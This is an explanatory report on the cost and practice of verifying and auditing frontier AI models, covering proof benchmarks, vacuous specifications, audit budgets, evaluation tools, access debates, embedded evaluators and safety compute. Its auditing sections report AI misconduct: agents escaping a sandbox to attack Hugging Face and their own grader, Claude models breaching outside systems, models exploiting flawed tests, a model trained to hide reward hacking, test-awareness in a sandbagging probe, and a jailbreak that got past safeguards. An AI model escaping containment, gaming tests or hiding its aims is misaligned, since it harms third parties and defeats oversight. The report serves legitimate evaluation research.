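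Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on two kinds of task. In DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs, the model restores missing hints. In their own benchmark, it receives only a specification and writes both the program and the proof, usually with five attempts. VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, consists of competition problems in Rust, with specifications, programs and reference proofs. The table gives the success rate of the best single model on each task.

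| Task | Date | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Restore hints in Dafny | June 2024 | 68% |
| Restore hints in Dafny | September 2025 | 89% |
| Write program and proof in Dafny | September 2025 | 67.5% |
| Write program and proof in Verus | September 2025 | 30.9% |
| Write program and proof in Lean | September 2025 | 17.9% |
| Prove a given program in Verus, one attempt | May 2026 | 13.95% |
| Prove the same kind of program in Lean, many attempts | October 2026 | 100% |

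The last result comes from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* by Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), who work at Asymptotic. The company makes the verifier, Rust-Prover, and uses it on blockchain software. Rust-Prover translates each program and its specification into Lean, turning the specification into one or more theorems. The 1,007 problems produced 1,325 theorems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them.

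The model had up to three hours and 40 official checks for each theorem, and could run Lean any number of times between checks. It was not allowed to change the program or the theorem. Rust-Prover also rejected any proof that relied on extra axioms (assumptions accepted without proof) or contained "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. About 71 percent of the proofs passed their first official check.

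The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the most expensive cost $5.67. The whole run took 35 hours and cost $1,792 at list prices. In a second run, Serbanuta and colleagues gave every theorem first to a cheaper model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and gave Opus only the theorems Luna failed to prove. This run also proved every theorem. Its recorded cost was $643, which excludes some sessions with no cost record.

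The jump from 14 to 100 percent overstates how much the models improved between May and October, because a model had one attempt in Verus in the earlier test, while Opus could use Lean's error messages to correct its work. But the choice of model also matters a lot. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at medium effort for about 50 cents each.

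The accepted proof for digit reversal added about 150 lines of Lean. If the other proofs were about as long, the run produced some 200,000 lines, roughly as many as the seL4 proof, for less than $2,000. The comparison overstates what the model achieved because these were short, unrelated programs, whereas the parts of an operating-system kernel affect one another. Bursuc and colleagues found that success fell as solutions grew longer, and most of their tasks needed fewer than 100 lines.

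AI provers have also completed much larger proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gauss, a system from Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. For 8 dimensions, Gauss started from a detailed plan that people had prepared, but for 24 it worked from the original paper.

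Proofs in hard mathematics cost more than proofs about routine code. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) cites a system that solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult undergraduate contest, for $50 each. An expert's time would still cost far more for most proofs of this kind.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chat service, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That average doesn't appear to include problems the model failed to solve. If the model used the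 same amount of computing on each of the 4,000 problems, it used the equivalent of about 32 ChatGPT Pro hours per family of results.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the manuscripts' main results have a Lean proof. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. A sign error is the kind of mistake that a proof assistant catches.

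As of early October, no independent verification of the collection had appeared. OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that the group did not endorse the proofs. Outsiders can run the checker on results that have a Lean version, but they still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem claimed in the manuscript, and that nobody had proved it before.

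The cost of such results is also uncertain. OpenAI had already published ten results in August, all with Lean proofs. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reads it as the cost of each. He also notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

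The release is good evidence that a model can produce many research-level proofs, but weaker evidence of how many are correct or what they cost. It also shows that a model can produce proofs faster than people can understand them.

### Programs that meet a bad specification

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not say what its author meant. Suppose a programmer asks for the largest number in a list. A correct specification of the result, r, has two conditions:

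- r is one of the numbers in the list.
- r is at least as large as every number in the list.

Without the first condition, a program could return a million for a list of small numbers. Without the second, it could return the smallest number. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification called "MaxCorrect" that requires only that the result, r, be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification. Given the list 5, 3, 7, it returns 0 instead of 7, but Dafny still accepts the proof because the proof is valid.

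Such mistakes are common in AI-generated work. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an existing system that has a language model write programs in Dafny before translating them into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7 percent of those had no condition on the output. For these, Dafny had checked little more than that they were well formed and would finish running. The system's instructions to the model didn't ask for such conditions, so the researchers blame the practice of reporting that a verifier accepted a program as if this showed the program was correct.

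They also tested their own system, which requires each program to refer to a separate specification. On two benchmarks, 11 and 15 percent of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful proofs by hand and found that about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 percent had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language.

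A specification can also leave out something that its author took for granted. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified solutions to 75 of 100 easy programming problems. After translation from Dafny into Python, only 32 passed the original tests. The rest gave no wrong answers but ran out of time or memory, which the proofs had not covered. The translation probably contributed to these failures.

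Cheaper proofs don't solve this problem, because a prover takes the specification as given. Serbanuta and colleagues started with specifications that experts had already reviewed. VeriContest tested whether models could write specifications from plain descriptions. GPT-5.5, the best of them, succeeded on 48 percent of the problems, although it wrote correct programs for 92 percent.

VeriContest checks a specification by running it on examples. The specification should accept every correct output and reject every deliberately wrong one. The "MaxCorrect" specification fails this check if an example pairs the list 5, 3, 7 with the wrong answer 0. But the method works only if the right answers are already known, and it can miss mistakes that none of the examples reveal.

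For a property such as harm, people would have to supply those answers by judging cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could reduce this work by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases that two candidate specifications classify differently, so that people only have to judge those cases. This would save a lot of labour, but if both candidates miss the same kind of harm, they will classify it the same way and nobody will be asked to judge it.

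## What it takes to audit a frontier model

Since nobody has an accepted formal definition of harm, auditors run a model through test tasks and judge what it does. The cost of an audit has five parts:

audit cost = (tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token) + sandboxes + human baselines + elicitation + staff

The part in brackets is the inference bill. Human baselines are measurements of how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. Elicitation is drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better tools. An auditor can estimate the inference bill before starting, but the other parts are harder to predict because they depend largely on skilled labour.

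### The inference bill

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The models worked as agents, taking a series of actions with tools instead of answering a single question. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens, at an average of about 115,000 tokens and $1.84 per run, or $16 per million tokens.

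A price like this adds up when the auditor is looking for something rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs, and the auditor wants a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The formula given earlier for sampling failures puts the number of runs at

n ≥ ln(1/0.05) / 0.0001 ≈ 30,000.

These runs cost $1.84 each, or $55,000 in total. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, the auditor needs 3 million runs, which cost $5.5 million. These figures are for one behaviour in one model under one set of conditions.

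Auditors also have to find the behaviour in the transcripts. Thirty thousand runs contain about three real cases, and a person reading each transcript for five minutes would need 2,500 hours to get through them all. Auditors usually give this job to another model. If the grading model misses half of the real cases, the auditor needs 60,000 runs for the same 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If it also flags 1 percent of harmless transcripts, people have to check about 600 false alarms, which takes 50 hours.

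Many tests need much longer runs. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in a cyberattack test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and results were still improving at the highest budget. At Kapoor and Stroebl's average price, an attempt that used all 100 million tokens would cost $1,600, and 30,000 such attempts would cost $48 million. Developers charge less for text that a model has already processed, so the actual cost would be lower, but still far more than most outside auditors can afford.

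The cost of auditing is also rising. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running frontier models on benchmarks becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models are larger and reason at greater length. At that rate, a $40,000 set of tests would cost $120,000 to $720,000 a year later. Reaching a fixed score becomes cheaper over time, but this does little to help auditors because they mostly have to test the newest models.

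An auditor who spends less will miss more on some subjects than on others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best scores rose 48 percent faster than scores adjusted for the cost of the run, and progress had levelled off among models below a fixed price. The difference was only 12 percent on a programming benchmark and 14 percent on a mathematics benchmark.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

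A model's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier parts of the work to make room for more. An auditor with a simpler harness would have reported a lower score. OpenAI calls such avoidable errors a measurement failure, and says that a result still improving with more budget is only a lower bound.

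However, Kapoor and Stroebl found that asking models to reason for longer reduced accuracy in most of their comparisons, so an auditor can't just run the test once at the most expensive setting. Trying three harnesses at three levels of reasoning multiplies the inference bill by nine, not counting the cost of the engineers who build the harnesses.

For dangerous abilities, the cost of a success can matter more than the success rate. If each attempt costs $1,600 and one in fifty works, an attacker pays $80,000 on average for a success. If the attacker can afford that, reporting only the 2 percent success rate makes the model look safer than it is.

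High scores need checking too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could do tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. Its staff then read the runs and found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An auditor who skipped this review to save money would have published the 13-hour figure.

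### Human baselines and staff time

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Errors in the human times therefore cause errors in the time horizon. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates.

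Suppose METR paid three people $100 an hour to attempt each of the remaining 26 tasks. At eight hours per attempt, this would cost

26 × 3 × 8 × $100 = $62,400.

METR can afford that, but it is a minimum, since many of the tasks take longer and some people will fail or give up. The cost also rises with the models' abilities. Paying three people to do a task that takes a month of full-time work, or 160 hours, would cost $48,000, and the auditor would have to find three experts who were free for that long. A newer model might be out by the time they finished. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report from November, states that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

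Staff time is often the largest cost. Apollo Research has assigned six people to a four-month assessment at OpenAI, or 24 person-months of work. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year, that costs $500,000, nine times as much as the 30,000 runs in the earlier example. Smaller projects can still be useful. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and a pair from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both projects found new weaknesses.

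The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had too little staff time for the amount of evidence. Its three researchers had six days on site, or about 144 working hours between them. The agents under investigation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and reading those alone, at a minute each, would have taken nearly 1,200 hours. The researchers therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than people. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

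### Inspect, Petri and Bloom

Auditors have good free software for running tests. The most general tool is Inspect, which AISI wrote and released as open source. It gives the model its tasks and tools, starts a sandbox for each run, scores the results and keeps a log that others can examine. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR moved from its own framework to Inspect and re-evaluated models, because a change of software can change the scores. Inspect saves engineering work, but the auditor still has to choose good tasks and a fair way of scoring them.

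Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, automates more of the work. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a company that asks its AI assistant to hide a safety problem. One model, the auditor, plays the company and its computer systems over many turns of conversation with the model being tested. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for deception and other bad behaviour. A researcher can explore hundreds of situations this way without writing code for each.

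Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, starts from a behaviour instead of a situation. The researcher describes a behaviour, such as flattery, and Bloom generates scenarios that might provoke it, runs them and estimates how often it occurs. Anthropic compared the scores from Bloom's judge with human ratings of 40 transcripts, and the best judge model had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings (1 would mean identical rankings). It also tested Bloom on ten models that it had instructed to behave oddly, using system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation), and Bloom distinguished nine of them from an ordinary model.

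These results suggest that Bloom can detect common behaviours and rank models by them. Forty transcripts provide very little evidence about how the judge handles a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, where even a low false-alarm rate would produce false alarms that far outnumber the real cases. It is likewise safer to use Petri to find transcripts for people to read than to measure rates. Both tools also depend on the tested model treating an invented scene as real.

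Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. To check whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose, Apollo Research told it that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But its reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, showed moderate or strong signs that it suspected a test in 52 percent of the samples, compared with none in a version without the threat. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than they look, and an auditor who saw only the answers would not have known this.

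### The hidden-objective experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested auditors on a model with a known flaw. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers but sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers gave a version of Claude invented documents about mistakes that reward models make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit these mistakes. The resulting model tried to get high scores from reward models even when this didn't help the user, and avoided admitting it.

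Four teams had three days to investigate the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not discover the objective.

The result supports giving auditors deep access, but the experiment was small, with one model and only one team limited to black-box access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. The training data contained documents describing the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. Such documents might not exist in a real case, though a realistic audit would probably be harder for every team, including one with only black-box access.

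### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and finding no problems with those is weak evidence about the rest. With access to the weights, the auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, fine-tune the model to bring out abilities that its safety training has hidden, and look for the cause of a failure. Documents about training help the auditor decide where to look.

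One reply is that a black-box test can match the threat, because people who misuse a closed model normally have only black-box access. They also face the whole product, including filters that the weights don't contain, so an auditor should attack the product to find out whether its safeguards hold up. AISI's expert testers did this with GPT-5.5 and found a single technique that got past its safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. This argument applies to safeguards against users, but not to models that hide what they can do or to thieves who steal the weights.

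Another reply is that deep access demands a lot from a developer and may help the auditor little. White-box methods are still immature, and in Goyal and colleagues' experiment the value of deeper access depended on the task. But an auditor usually doesn't know in advance which kind of problem the model has, so this reply is a better argument for matching access to the question than for refusing access.

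Developers also worry about leaks. To reduce that risk, Casper and colleagues suggested keeping the work on the developer's own machines and using contracts like those of financial auditors. Developers have begun to accept such arrangements, though they set the terms.

More recently, the debate has turned to when auditors get access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses internally, and those risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An auditor couldn't learn about any of this from a released model, even with full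 access to its weights.

### Isolation

To test whether a model can hack, an auditor has to give it something realistic to attack. If the sandbox has a gap, the model may attack something real instead. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during such a test, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, and they also tried to compromise the program that graded them. About 95 percent of the agents ran an unreleased internal research model.

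Anthropic had similar failures. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into outside organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces these incidents to misconfigured evaluations.

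Renting the machines for a sandbox is cheap. At an assumed 20 cents an hour, 30,000 one-hour runs would cost $6,000. Most of the expense is engineering. The auditor has to recreate the software and services the task needs inside the sandbox, close every route to the outside, and check the barrier again whenever the setup changes. Staff also have to watch the runs as they happen, because reading the logs the next day would be too late to stop an attack. METR argued in October that AI systems might start to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so developers should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

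Preventing an incident costs much less than dealing with one. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), slowed other development and stopped work on its next model. A small nonprofit that caused such an incident might not survive the legal claims.

Auditors have to protect their systems from outside attackers as well as contain the models they test. METR (2026) reports that thieves stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit for running public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR spent more on security as a result. By the end of August, it had also scanned its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during them.

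Much of this cost is the same for ten runs as for 10,000, which puts small auditors at a disadvantage. They can avoid the cost by working in the developer's own test environment, but then they depend on the company they are auditing to contain the model and keep honest logs.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On September 12, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman made a similar pledge. At the end of the month, both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encourages developers to work with independent auditors.

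The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that on October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

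Under terms Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can object publicly without revealing the removed information. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

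METR has this access because it is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors. The table shows what each announced evaluator examines and the main limits on its work. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Mother Jones, and the agreements quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

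| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model design or customer data; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI has to confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
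| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and later the monitoring system | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can read the raw reasoning of a few models, including at least one internal model, and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. The restriction on publishing about internal models is serious because an internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. However, Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public which requests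 for access OpenAI turned down.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo can ask to speak to people who are not on OpenAI's approved list. But if such an employee approaches Apollo first, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to deter anyone with a complaint about the company.

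Employees may also be cautious because OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety in October. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Former colleagues told one of the dismissed researchers that they were now afraid to speak.

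METR's work at Anthropic shows what deeper access can produce. In November it published a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, it found. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data on unreleased models made the change much easier to see. Outsiders could not have collected that data from public products.

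But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore can't check one of the main reasons for or against METR's worry.

### Annual audits by law

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them. In Illinois, SB 315 introduces annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. A legal duty would give auditors steady work and a reason to hire and train people before the first audits are due. If each audit took as much staff time as Apollo's pilot, auditing five developers a year would require ten person-years. The cost would be modest, but few people have the skills, and many of them already work for the developers.

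An annual audit can still miss a great deal, because several model releases would fall between one audit and the next. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in late June and its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The internal models behind the worst incident of 2026 could appear and disappear without an auditor testing them. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures, which change more slowly, while embedded evaluators are better suited to following its models.

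### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It also acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better.

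The arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive, but the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, so Accenture could lose other work over a damaging report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

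Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI still covers the cost of compute, supplies the devices and office space, and approves the staff. This is reasonable in one respect, since only OpenAI can run its unreleased models, but it also lets OpenAI limit an assessment without editing the report. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If the developer provides compute for only 3,000, the chance falls to 26 percent. Developers have supplied evaluators in this way for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, mentions that AI companies had given METR compute credits and non-public access.

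Independent donations give an evaluator more freedom. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough for more than 38 million runs at Kapoor and Stroebl's average price. Access to models is now harder for METR to get than money. Developers still control that access, and they may not grant it again to an evaluator that publishes harsh findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, so they can favour agreeable ones even without paying them.

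Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators station inside large banks. Those supervisors work for the regulator, and a bank can't replace one it dislikes. An AI developer, however, can decline to renew an evaluator's agreement or offer the next one to someone else. Government or pooled funding would be closer to the banking model if whoever ran the fund also chose the auditor and set the scope of the audit. If the developer kept those decisions, the auditor would still depend on it for the next audit.

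## How frontier laboratories divide compute between safety and capability research

Frontier laboratories decide how much compute to give their own safety researchers and outside evaluators. Anthropic has published an estimate of how it divided its research compute during one week in July 2026.

### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September, estimates that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment (making a model's aims match what its developers intend), interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work.

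Anthropic separately reported that safety took about 12 percent of the compute used for R&D driven by AI agents. Some press reports misstate this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) states that AI-driven work made up 12 percent of all R&D compute. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, states that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". This treats the figures as shares of all of Anthropic's compute rather than its R&D compute, and reduces safety research to monitoring.

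Read correctly, the two figures also limit how much R&D compute the agents can have used. Call the agents' share of R&D compute a, and safety's share of the remaining compute h. Then

0.12 × a + h × (1 − a) = 0.06.

If agents drove a quarter of the compute, 4 percent of the rest went to safety. If they drove half, none of the rest did, so the agents' share can't have been much above half. Safety may get a larger share of agent-driven compute because agents can run many small experiments unaided while people still manage the largest training runs, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

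To get these numbers, Anthropic had to label its work as safety or capability, and the labels were rough because much research serves both purposes. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic classed compute as capability when it advanced both equally, and therefore called its figures conservative. How conservative they are depends on how much compute serves both equally. Suppose that of 100 units of compute, 6 clearly serve safety, 10 serve both equally and 84 serve capability. Anthropic's rule gives a safety share of 6 percent. Splitting the mixed work evenly would give 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would give 16 percent.

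One week is a small sample because a single large training run can greatly change the total. If safety uses 6 units out of 100 and a run that uses 40 units ends, safety's share rises to 10 percent until other R&D takes over the chips, even though the safety work has not changed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, which should show how much the share varies over time.

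The share of compute a laboratory spends on safety also doesn't measure the share of effort it spends there. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. The Jacobian lens, for example, takes only a few chip-hours to build, but researchers could spend months working out what its readings mean. A laboratory could therefore employ many safety researchers and still report that safety uses a low share of its compute.

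Counting publications would not solve these problems well. A count weights a paper on one linear probe, which might need 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, the same as the Gemma Scope paper, which needed about 35 million times as much. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their best capability research secret, so safety's share of a laboratory's papers could be far higher than its share of the laboratory's research. That share of papers could also rise just because the company had stopped publishing its other work.

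### The totals behind the share

Six percent of a frontier laboratory's research compute is a large amount to anyone outside such a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The estimates draw on financial filings, the companies' statements about electrical power, outside analysts and Epoch AI's own study of data centres.

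| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies own huge numbers of chips and use many of them for other purposes. OpenAI's figure is better supported because the company has disclosed its total power use for three consecutive years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. OpenAI used most of its compute for R&D in 2024, but split it roughly equally between R&D and inference for users in 2025.

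Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about 10 percent went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D. The share for final training runs was also small at two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before selling shares, at 23 percent for MiniMax and 12 percent for Z.ai. A laboratory could therefore give more compute to safety without cutting its next training run, by drawing on its large pool of experimental compute.

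For Anthropic, the best evidence on the split comes from its registration statement, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. The filing doesn't divide this sum between research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used other figures in the accounts to work out limits on how much went to each.

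| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | at most $1.02 billion | at most $2.38 billion | at most 27% |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.12 billion | at most $0.64 billion | at most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion | at least 66% |

The first row is the cost of revenue, or what Anthropic spends to provide the service customers pay for. It is an upper limit on the compute for paying customers, presumably because it includes some expenses other than compute. The last row is the total minus the first two rows, so it is a lower limit. It also includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, which may have little to do with research.

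If the July week was typical and everything in the last row counted as R&D, safety accounted for about 4 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, or $360 million in six months. That is about five times the $71 million that METR raised. Applying the same percentages to Epoch AI's estimate for December 2025 gives about 47,000 H100-equivalents used for safety. This calculation mixes dates and treats shares of spending as shares of chips, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and Anthropic has added a lot of compute since.

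Still, it gives an idea of scale. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, 47,000 of them could do all the arithmetic for Gemma Scope in about half an hour. They could train sparse autoencoders with 34 million features for every layer of Kimi K3 in about 16 hours, if they did nothing else and storage were fast enough. Anthropic's safety researchers have many other uses for their compute, but a small share of a frontier laboratory's chips is enough for most of the methods whose compute requirements are known.

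### Competition for chips

A small share of compute limits safety research because chips are scarce. Anthropic says in its filing that all its work shares a single pool of compute, and that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. Every chip that a safety team uses could instead be used to earn money or train a better model. According to Tom's Hardware, the company doesn't disclose how it decides between these uses.

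Capability researchers also lose compute to other projects. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. When a safety team doesn't get the chips it asked for, the reason may likewise be that managers considered another project more urgent, rather than that they were indifferent to safety.

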